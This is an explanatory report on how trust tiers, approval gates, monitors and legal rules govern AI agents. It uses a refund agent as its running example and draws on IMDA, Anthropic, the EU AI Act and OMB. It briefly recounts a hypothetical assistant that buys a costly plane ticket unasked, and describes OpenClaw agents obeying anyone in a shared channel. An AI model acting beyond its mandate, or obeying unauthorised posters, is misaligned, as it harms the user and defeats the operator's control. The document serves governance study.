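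*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) of the Responsible AI Institute, proposes an explicit rule, though it is not an official standard. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Several of these resemble IMDA's factors, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the reach of the agent's systems. Others are more specific, such as whether the agent directs other agents, how long it remembers things, and how many routes data could take out of the system. The assessor also picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels.

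The framework then calculates the average and finds the highest single score. The rules are:

- **Tier 1, low risk:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2, medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy at L3 or L4 also tips a borderline case into this tier.
- **Tier 3, high risk:** any dimension scores 3, or autonomy is at L5.

Under these rules, the highest score decides the tier, apart from the extra rules about autonomy. Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate low risk from medium, but it has almost no effect, because the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores above 1, and a single 2 is already enough for Tier 2.

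These risk tiers select controls, not permissions. Tier 1 calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds, for example, a kill switch, and Tier 3 calls for measures such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval. Using autonomy as an input is less of a problem here because the tier determines how much governance a proposed design needs. An operator would still have to decide whether the design should have that much autonomy.

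The paper's only demonstration is a set of illustrative scores for seven types of agent. Four types are placed in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is placed in Tier 2, because it keeps some memory during a session and may see confidential code, although the paper elsewhere gives Tier 1 as the expected result for that kind of tool.

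The refund agent shows how hard it is to stay out of the top tier. The rubric gives anything public-facing a 3 for "blast radius", the scale of potential harm, so an agent that deals directly with customers would be Tier 3 whether its limit was $50 or $5,000. Yet the paper's own example of a transaction agent scores 1 for both blast radius and authority to act, and ends up in Tier 2, although the rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. If the paper that sets out the rubric can score a payment agent this way, two companies using it could easily score the same agent differently.

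Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They do not report testing whether separate assessors assign the same tier, or whether agents in higher tiers do more harm. The Responsible AI Institute also issues trust badges under the TrustX name, so it has an interest in the framework's adoption. The institute plans to have organisations in its TrustX for Finance programme test systems on real use cases, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

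### Averages, products and the highest score

Suppose the retailer scores the refund agent on three factors from 1 to 3, with 3 the riskiest (the scores here are invented). It gives 3 for reversibility, because it can't easily recover the money, and 1 each for task complexity and system complexity. The average is (3 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 1.7, which looks like a medium-to-low risk. The average is lower than the highest score, 3, only because the task and system are simple, and that doesn't make a wrong payment any easier to recover.

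Averaging hides a single high score more as factors are added. With one 3 and eleven 1s, the average is about 1.2. TrustX's example of a decision support system averages 1.42, below the 1.5 threshold, even though it handles regulated data and scores 3 for data sensitivity. Using the highest score instead of the average puts it in the top tier.

When risk scores are averaged, it can help to also measure how unevenly they are spread. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) calculates a weighted average risk from 0 to 100 for each action an agent might take, and the variance of the underlying scores. Its sample thresholds approve an action automatically below 30 and send it to a person above 60. For example, three equally weighted risks of 0.8, 0 and 0 (on a scale from 0 to 1) have an average of about 27, low enough for automatic approval. Their concentration measure, which is 200 times the standard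 deviation, is about 75 out of 100. This indicates that one risk dominates, and *AURA* recommends a targeted review in such cases. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so an organisation that copied them without the concentration measure would approve the action automatically.

Users also need to choose the weights carefully. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest that a user could give 50% of the weight to universal factors, 40% to industry factors and 10% to risks specific to the action. An action with the highest possible specific risk and no other risk would then score 10 out of 100.

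A third option is to multiply. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent as

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access,

where the maximum scores are 10 for impact, 5 for autonomy and 20 for tool access. The highest possible total is 38. Its Tier 1 is the *riskiest*, the reverse of Dayos and TrustX, and starts at 28.5. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and anything lower is Tier 3.

Multiplying impact by likelihood makes sense because a disaster that can't happen poses no risk. But multiplication also lets a low score offset a high one. An agent with the maximum impact of 10, an autonomy score of 1 and the maximum tool access gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the safest tier. That is reasonable if low autonomy means that people actually check the agent's actions. If they approve everything by reflex, an agent with dangerous tools and no effective human oversight still gets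 the lightest classification.

Taking the highest score has a much longer history in computer security, where people call it the "high-water mark". NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, applies to US federal systems other than national security systems. For each type of information on a system, an agency rates the harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. The system's rating for each of the three is the highest given to any type of information on it.

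One of the standard's examples is a power plant's control system, which holds sensor data and routine office information. Corrupting the sensor data could do great harm, so the whole system is rated high for integrity, even though the office information alone would rate lower. The system is rated high for availability for the same reason. The plant's managers also raise the confidentiality rating from low to moderate, because a leak could reveal how the system itself works.

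NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, applies the high-water mark again, this time across the three objectives. A system rated high on any objective is high-impact and must start from the strictest of three sets of controls. NIST does this because the objectives depend on each other, so a failure of one usually affects the rest. Similarly, an attacker who tricks an agent into revealing a password (a read) may use it to change records (a write).

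These standards also avoid the problem with autonomy. FIPS 199 rates only impact, leaving threats and vulnerabilities to a separate part of the risk assessment. FIPS 200 requires agencies to determine the impact level before they choose controls, so adding an approval gate in response to a high rating can't lower that rating.

One objection to the high-water mark is that it puts too many agents in the top tier. If each of twelve factors had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would have at least one 3, compared with 27% if there were only three factors. Real factors aren't independent, but a longer checklist still tends to produce more top-tier agents, which may partly explain why none of TrustX's seven examples is low risk. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find their rule too restrictive, but reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset one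 high-risk property. That is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't help an operator decide which agents to watch most closely when nearly all of them are in the same tier.

US national security systems keep more detail in their ratings. *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), adopts FIPS 199 but rejects the second step in FIPS 200. A system keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each rating has its own controls. CNSS says this allows finer choices and leaves less to adjust afterwards.

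An operator could treat an agent the same way, taking the highest relevant score within each class of action and keeping the classes separate, so that a high score for payments doesn't restrict order lookups.

### When a review is worth its cost

Scores from 1 to 3 can rank actions, but they can't show that $50 is a better limit than $500. For that, the retailer has to compare the cost of human review with the losses it prevents. If *p* is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review, then reviewing each action pays when

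p × d × L > c.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and each review costs $3 of an employee's time. These numbers are invented. The last column shows the error rate at which a review would pay for itself.

| Loss from one wrong refund | Expected loss that a review prevents | Is a $3 review worth it? | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.35 | No | 8.6% |
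| $200 | $1.40 | No | 2.1% |
| $2,000 | $14 | Yes | 0.21% |
| $20,000 | $140 | Yes | 0.021% |

With these numbers, review starts to pay at a loss of about $429, so the retailer could raise its limit well above $50.

Nobody knows on the agent's first day whether its error rate is really 1%. The supplier may have tested the agent, but with other complaints and another shop's returns policy. If the true rate is 0.1%, review pays for itself only from about $4,290. If it is 10%, review pays for itself from about $43, so even the $50 limit is slightly too high. The same formula can therefore justify limits that differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on the error rate the retailer guesses.

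IMDA's likelihood factors give reasons to expect more errors from one agent than another, but they don't show whether the error rate is 0.1% or 10%. Dayos's questions leave out the error rate, since severity and reversibility are about *L* and the feasibility of oversight is largely about *c*. This omission is sensible for a starting tier because it bases the decision on things the organisation can know in advance.

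The other numbers are uncertain too. If tired reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the break-even loss rises from $429 to $1,500. Following the formula would then mean less review because reviewers catch fewer errors, when the retailer might do better to improve the review. The error rate may also depend on the limit, since a higher limit gives dishonest customers more reason to try to fool the agent. Some losses are also hard to estimate. It is much harder to put a dollar figure on sending one customer's complaint to another than on a mistaken refund.

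The calculation is still useful without an exact error rate if the retailer works backwards from the loss. To let the agent pay $50 refunds unreviewed, the retailer only needs good reason to think the rate is below 8.6%, and a modest trial might provide that. For $20,000 payments, it would need good reason to expect fewer than about one error in 4,700, which is very hard to establish for an agent that has never worked there. Whoever signs the assessment should record the error rate they assumed, so that the retailer can compare it with the first month's results.

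## Developer, operator and user: who makes the choice

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this. The model developer, which trains the model, could have made it more reliable. The system deployer, which builds and runs the product around the model, could have made the assistant ask before acting. The user could have refused to let an unreliable assistant buy things, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase.

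When the developer, operator and user could each have prevented a mistake, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it, but they don't say who. A footnote explains that their three parties are a way of sorting safety practices, and that responsibility may depend on the setting. For a diagnostic agent, more responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses it, and on the company that made it if it is a consumer app.

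OpenAI's paper is now mostly of historical interest, but people still use its three-party division. The division needs one adjustment for the refund agent, because one company trains the model, a supplier builds the agent, and the retailer puts it to work. "System deployer" could mean either the supplier or the retailer. The supplier knows how the agent works, while the retailer knows its own customers, payment system and returns policy.

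### What model developers publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the higher level should take precedence in a conflict. A few hard rules apply whatever anyone else asks for, while a larger set of defaults can be overridden. For example, a hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb, but the model should generally agree to make fun of a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the user's request.

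The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists the order of authority in a version dated 18 December 2025 as root, system, developer and user. "Developer" is confusing here because OpenAI uses it for a company that builds on its model, while OpenAI itself sets the root rules.

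In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic names three "principals" whose instructions its Claude models should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Operators can change or restrict Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's usage policies. They can also let users change it, but can't give users more latitude than operators have.

These documents deal mainly with instructions, so neither company's hierarchy settles a trust tier, such as whether a refund agent may pay $50 or $500. The roles don't match the refund example neatly either. If the supplier builds on Claude, the supplier is the "operator" in Anthropic's sense, and the customer typing the complaint is the user. The retailer can influence the model only through the settings the supplier offers.

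The hierarchies also depend on the model behaving as its developer intended, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always do so. Anthropic generally prefers training good judgement to imposing strict rules, but it says rules make the most sense where errors are so serious that predictability is critical. A limit on payments is a good candidate for such a rule.

### What each party knows

The developer knows the model best and can test it on a scale that few customers could afford. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers that the company ran before changing one default in its coding agent. A developer that finds a dangerous setting can also correct it for everyone at once.

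But the developer often can't see how customers use its model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents. Anthropic couldn't reliably group the calls into sessions, tell whether the financial trades among them were real, or see whether a person reviewed the work later. If the developer of the refund agent's model had to set the refund limit, it would do so knowing almost nothing about the shop.

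The operator does know the setting. The retailer can find out how much an average order costs, how often customers lie, and which employee could review a large refund. It also decides whether to use an agent at all, and IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. (Laws may add duties of their own, which a later section covers.)

The main objection to leaving the choice to the operator is that the operator gains from speed but doesn't bear all the harm from a mistake. One IMDA case study covers Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires for a large financial institution. Cyber Sierra says the agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The figure is the vendor's own, but a manager who expects savings even close to it will be reluctant to add approval gates. If the retailer's agent leaks a customer's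 address, the customer suffers most of the harm, while the retailer has already benefited from the savings.

The operator may also know little about an agent it buys. IMDA warns that it can be hard to tell what information a vendor's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, and how it stores data. It advises operators to ask vendors for disclosures, narrowly limited access keys and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't supply these, the operator can look for another product or give the agent less to do, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data. An operator's ignorance about an agent is then a reason for a lower tier. (Whether a vendor's agent should be treated like an outside contractor is a question for the next section but one.)

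The user knows the task. A support employee, for example, may notice that a $40 refund is wrong because the customer called yesterday about a different parcel. Shavit and colleagues note that the user may also be best placed to watch the agent work. But users get tired, and they may lack the skill to judge what they see. IMDA's example is someone who has an agent write software but can't tell whether the code is any good. A fair amount of data now shows what users choose, at least for one product.

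### How users set their own permissions

Anthropic found that people give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. At the time, Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so users had to change the default to give it this autonomy.

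Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action (approval gates) to watching and stepping in (supervision).

This may be right, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. When Anthropic had Claude sort the interruptions by reason, the most common was to give the agent missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Few of the interruptions in the published list were made because the agent was about to do something dangerous. Some of the rise could also come from cautious users leaving, since people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times.

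Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so a high rate is expected, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. Users reject 39% of the prompts that present a whole plan. People do seem to review proposals that are worth their attention, which is an argument for asking for their approval less often and on larger decisions.

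By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that permits any Python program permits nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

These are a company's figures about its own product, and its users are mostly programmers, who can often test an agent's work before releasing it. A payroll clerk might behave differently. But the figures measure what a large number of people did, and they make it hard to rely on users to keep an agent at its starting tier, since many will raise it if they can.

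### A ceiling, a default and a narrower choice

One way to use what each party knows is to let all three choose, but give them different powers. The developer sets a ceiling and a default. The operator picks a level at or below the ceiling. The user may only restrict the agent further. IMDA's guidance allows for part of this, since users may add their own checkpoints to the organisation's, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

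For a money limit, the rule is

limit = min(*c*, *o*, *u*),

where *c* is the developer's ceiling, *o* the operator's limit and *u* the user's. If the operator hasn't chosen a limit, the default takes the place of *o*. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent sets a ceiling of $500 and a default of $200:

| What happens | Retailer's limit | Employee's limit | What the agent may pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
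| Both choose | $50 | $20 | $20 |
| Only the retailer chooses | $50 | None | $50 |
| The employee tries to raise the limit | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| The retailer asks for more than the ceiling | $1,000 | None | $500 |
| Nobody chooses | None | None | $200 |

This arrangement limits the damage from each party's weakness. The supplier doesn't need to know the right limit for every shop. The retailer may be in a hurry, but it can't set the limit above $500, and employees who approve by habit can't raise it at all.

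However, the ceiling gives less protection than it seems to. The supplier wants to sell to both jewellers and phone-case shops, so it will set the ceiling high enough for jewellers. For most customers, a limit of $500 rules out only the most reckless choices, so the operator's decision still matters most.

Letting users narrow the agent's permissions but not widen them also has a drawback. Suppose a customer's flight leaves in an hour and she needs an $80 refund to buy a replacement suitcase. The employee on duty can see that her claim is good but can't raise the agent's limit. The retailer should have another way to handle this, which can be as simple as having the employee issue the refund herself, if her job allows it. The agent's limit then stays the same, and the payment is recorded under the employee's name.

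### When the layers conflict

Dollar limits are easy to combine because $20 is clearly stricter than $50. Anthropic's change to Claude Code is a harder case. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans, including the Team plan, start in "auto mode". The user no longer approves each action, and a classifier (a separate automated check) blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment and allows the rest.

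A small software firm on the Team plan might require engineers to approve every command. If its administrator has pinned that default in the product's settings, nothing changes. If the policy exists only in the staff handbook, engineers who haven't set their own default start in auto mode on 14 August. The developer has then changed the firm's tier without anyone at the firm deciding to. The administrator can turn auto mode off entirely, but has to know about the change first. For enterprise customers, Anthropic left the mode optional at first and promised to notify administrators.

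The developer can overrule the user as well. If an engineer has written a rule permitting any Python program, auto mode suspends it because the rule would let commands skip the classifier. The rule applies again when the engineer switches to another mode. Similarly, auto mode is meant never to approve sending secrets outside the organisation, but a user can switch modes or run the command by hand. This is reasonable for someone with a personal subscription, who is both operator and user. A company that wants a binding limit needs to enforce it where its employees can't turn it off.

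A bigger difficulty is that the firm's policy may not be the stricter one. In Anthropic's study, testers were partway through coding tasks when they saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't really have run. They rejected 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

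On these numbers, most autonomy scales are wrong, for this kind of danger, to place an agent that needs approval for every action below one that acts alone under an automated check. Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. An engineer who insists on approving every action to limit the agent's autonomy could be making a dangerous command more likely to run.

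The study has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a firm's engineers would. Each saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The result is also little guide to refunds, where a reviewer may know something about the customer that a classifier doesn't. But the retailer should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. In the earlier example, with a 1% error rate and $3 reviews, reviewers who caught 70% of errors paid for themselves once a wrong refund cost about $429. If they caught 13.6%, a wrong refund would have to cost about $2,200.

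The rule that the strictest layer wins works for things with an obvious order, such as amounts of money, lists of files and sets of tools, but not for choosing between kinds of oversight. The operator has to make that choice on evidence, and may have to ask the developer for that evidence.

### Who decides inside the operator

Someone at the retailer has to choose a limit, and IMDA suggests how an organisation might divide the work. The last column applies its suggestion to the refund agent.

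| Group | Duties | A decision about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data and ways to escalate problems | It may pay refunds, but it may not see card numbers |
| Product teams | Design, test, roll out and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | It will handle online orders first |
| Security teams | Set minimum safeguards and look for weaknesses by attacking the system | The payment system, not a prompt, must enforce the limit |
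| Users | Take training, follow the rules and report problems | They will report a wrong refund the same day |

IMDA's illustrative table covers most of what has to happen, but it doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for the $50 limit. Leaders might see the limit as a design detail, the product team might see it as a decision about how much risk to accept, and the security team might care only that some limit exists. Zeltser's matrix addresses this by requiring a named person to answer for each row.

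The accounting firm PwC Singapore comes closer to naming an owner. IMDA's case study of the firm's three-agent system, which drafts sections of internal reports, describes four roles. A use case owner remains accountable for the system's use and for human oversight, and confirms that the system suits its purpose. A technology risk team advises on access rights, tools and data. The AI Factory, PwC's internal development team, builds and monitors the system and handles model changes so that users don't have to. Users check and approve the drafts.

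This is clearer, but the case study doesn't cover what happens if the risk team wants less access than the owner does. The team "advises", so presumably the owner can overrule it. That may not matter much for a system that only writes drafts. For an agent that pays customers, the owner would probably be the manager whose costs the agent cuts, so it would be sensible to give somebody else a veto.

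Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, sets unusually exact limits for its payroll agent. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director must set them again each month, so a forgotten decision can't stay in force. Like the PwC case, this is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on errors.

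The drug company MSD reviews proposed agents more closely the higher their level of agency. It is also building a system that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't enable the highest levels until that system is in place.

At a company with 75,000 employees, sorting proposals by level means senior reviewers don't have to look at every meeting summariser. The weak point is the first step, when someone assigns the level. A team in a hurry has a reason to understate what its agent does, so someone outside the team should check at least a sample of the low ratings.

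MSD also sets its own default for agents that come inside other companies' software. Whatever the vendor allows, these agents may by default act only within the vendor's own product, not across MSD's other systems. As the operator, MSD chooses this lower tier because the vendor has probably tested its agent in its own product but may not have tested it elsewhere.

### Nobody can grant access they don't have

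Whoever makes the choice, IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Without such a rule, a junior employee who can't open the payroll files could set up an agent that can, and use it to find out what everyone earns. With the rule, an employee at the retailer who may approve refunds of up to $100 couldn't set the agent's limit at $500.

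The rule sets only an upper bound. An agent usually needs much less access than the person who sets it up, and giving it the same permissions can create more risk. An employee who may refund $50 at a time might handle 40 complaints in a day, while an agent with the same permission could issue thousands of refunds before anyone checks.

The rule runs into trouble when one agent serves many people. Suppose the retailer has an internal agent that answers questions from both clerks and managers. Clerks can see orders, while managers can see orders and supplier contracts. There are three ways to set the agent's access:

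- **Everything that anyone may see.** The agent can read the contracts, so a clerk may be able to get at them by asking.
- **Only what everyone may see.** The contracts are safe, but the agent is no use to a manager who needs them.
- **Whatever the person asking may see.** The agent opens a contract for a manager and refuses a clerk.

The last option is the best, but it is hard to build. IMDA points out that current systems for checking identity generally assume a single individual, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates further agents and passes some of its work to them. Even if the system identifies each person correctly, an agent with a long memory could read a contract for a manager on Monday and repeat a price from it to a clerk on Tuesday. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity and recording whom it is acting for each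 time, which makes a leak easier to trace but doesn't prevent it.

A retailer's customers have no access to its payment system, so if the rule limited an agent to the access of whoever makes the request, the agent could never pay a refund. The limit has to be based on the access of the employee who authorises the deployment. But the customer still writes the complaint that leads to the payment, so an outsider can influence how the agent uses a permission that only the employee could grant.

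### Defaults that nobody chose

The open-source assistant OpenClaw shows how a default can set an agent's entire trust tier. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), OpenClaw began as a hobby project and was released in November 2025 with few security controls. People can message it through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack to have it write reports, answer customers or fix code.

By default, OpenClaw gets all the privileges of the account that installs it. Unless the user turns on a sandbox, it can read any file the account can, including stored passwords and access keys. It often trusts messages from any channel it is connected to, so in a shared Slack channel it may obey anyone who posts. The user has to add approval gates for particular actions. Its logs go to a temporary folder that the computer clears on every restart, so a supervisor has little to check afterwards.

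Someone who installs an agent to tidy a calendar may give it wide access, with few checks on its actions and hardly any records. The agent may well comply with the rule about granting access, since it has no more access than the person who installed it. But if a finance manager installs it in a channel that includes an intern, the intern can now use the manager's access through the agent.

IMDA accepts that people may want to take some of these risks, because a personal assistant isn't much use without access to personal data, but it says that accepting them should be "an intentional decision". Developers have since fixed many of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, and more secure versions exist. IMDA still advises users to tighten the settings themselves, run the agent on a separate device or cloud machine, and give it its own accounts.

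Cautious defaults can loosen over time. CodeBuddy, the coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, may read files freely but has to ask before it edits one, and permission to edit lasts only for that session. Permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command, though CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. An engineer who approves a few requests a day could have given the agent a much higher tier by the end of the year without deciding to promote it. Permissions that expire avoid this but lead to more prompts, and people who see more prompts seem to read them less carefully.

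A supplier could instead ship the refund agent with the payment limit blank and block all payments until the retailer enters one. Some retailers would type in the first number that came to mind, but they would at least know they had chosen it, and the supplier could ask for the name of the person responsible. A retailer that keeps a supplier's default should record both that it accepted the default and what the value was, because the supplier may change it later.

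## When a regulator, auditor or certifier sets or checks the tier

The supplier of the refund agent earns more if shops give the agent more work, and the manager who sets its limit probably wants lower staff costs. Both gain from a high tier, while customers bear much of the harm from a mistake and have no say in it. This is the main reason to involve somebody who doesn't profit from the decision, such as a regulator, an auditor or a certification body.

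An outsider could choose the tier, cap it, or check how the company chose it. The rules in the EU and for US federal agencies sort uses of AI by what is at stake and attach duties to the serious ones, but the organisation still decides what its agent may do. Some proposals would go further by having an outsider test the agent before it gets a given level.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a system

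The EU AI Act attaches a long list of duties to systems it classes as "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

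The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. For the refund agent, that is the supplier, not the company that trained the underlying model. The supplier can therefore strongly influence the classification by how it describes the product.

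Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for nearly anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service that rules out hiring isn't enough if the sales page shows the agent ranking applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this approach a very significant expansion that could catch general-purpose chatbots and agents.

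The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

On the draft's reading, the refund agent would probably fare as follows:

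| Use of the agent | Likely class | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds of up to $50 | Not high-risk | Nobody has high-risk duties |
| Pays refunds of any size | Not high-risk | Nobody has high-risk duties |
| Screens job applicants, although the supplier's materials clearly and consistently exclude this | High-risk | The retailer |
| Screens job applicants, after the supplier sold it as an agent for any office task | High-risk | The supplier |

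The Act grades uses of AI and doesn't assign trust tiers to agents, so it treats a $50 limit the same as no limit. Even for the hiring agent, it doesn't specify which tools the agent may use or how many rejections the agent may send on its own. Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the Act has no corresponding scale of levels.

Adding an approval gate doesn't lower the class either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft guidelines, under which a system can't gain an exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement can't change what a system is for. This rule avoids the problem, described earlier, of a gate that lowers the risk score and so looks unnecessary. But the class reveals little about how dangerous a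 particular design is. A hiring agent that recommends rejections to a manager and one that sends them by itself would normally both be high-risk.

### When a provider may exempt itself

A provider may decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its use falls within Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. In hiring, these might cover an agent that:

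- puts CVs into a common format (a narrow procedural task)
- polishes a rejection letter that a manager has already written (improving finished human work)
- points out where a manager's scores depart from her usual pattern, for a person to look into (detecting deviations)
- translates applications before anyone assesses them (a preparatory task)

The provider can't use the exemption if the system profiles people, as an agent that scores applicants on their personal traits would. These conditions are also hard for agents to meet because agents combine steps. Arthur Cox reports that the draft classifies an agentic system with linked actions as a whole, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a component can lose the exemption if it belongs to a larger agentic system that influences decisions. The CV formatter may be harmless alone, but it is part of a high-risk system if it passes its output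 to an agent that ranks the candidates.

The provider makes this judgement itself and has to document it. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can disagree later. Outside assessment before sale is rare for Annex III systems and currently applies only to biometric ones, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. The supplier of a hiring agent would therefore check its own compliance and make the first decision on classification, even though it has the most to gain from a light one.

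### What the Act asks of operators

Under Article 25, an operator takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system (though a contract can divide the duties differently), substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. With an agent, the last of these is the easiest to do by accident. The retailer might need only a new instruction and access to the applicants' mailbox to turn its refund agent into a hiring agent, and its legal department might not hear about the change.

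Operators that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A junior recruiter who sees that the agent has rejected a good candidate but can't reverse the decision lacks the authority the Act requires. Operators must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and report the risk. Article 26 doesn't limit how many decisions one person can oversee, so an operator could give a qualified reviewer a thousand cases a day.

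None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the law to 27 July 2026.

Many systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. However, providers and operators of high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

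### US federal agencies judge their own uses

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, has a "high-impact" category similar to the EU's. It does not cover national security systems. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, health or access to public services.

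The agency itself decides whether a use meets that test. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients or determining whether someone remains eligible for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can overrule that judgement at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

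An agent that decides benefit claims could be high-impact whether or not a clerk approves each payment, because OMB, like the European Commission, doesn't treat human oversight as decisive. The phrase "principal basis" leaves an agency some room to argue that the clerk's judgement is the real basis for each decision, but that wouldn't be true in practice if she approved every claim the agent recommended.

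Before the agency puts AI to a high-impact use, it has to test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in developing the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. If the agency can't inspect a vendor's model, it can query the service and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and rely on the vendor to report the results honestly. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who work with it, and, where appropriate, let those affected by its decisions appeal to a person. An agency that doesn't comply has to stop using the AI.

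Only the Chief AI Officer, in coordination with other officials, can waive these requirements, and the officer can't delegate that power downwards. A waiver needs a written finding, based on the particular system and context, that the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and normally publish a summary.

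Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. A newly deployed agent is often a pilot, so at the starting tier an agency may face the fewest formal requirements when it knows least about how the agent will behave. The small scale limits the damage, but OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's size or length.

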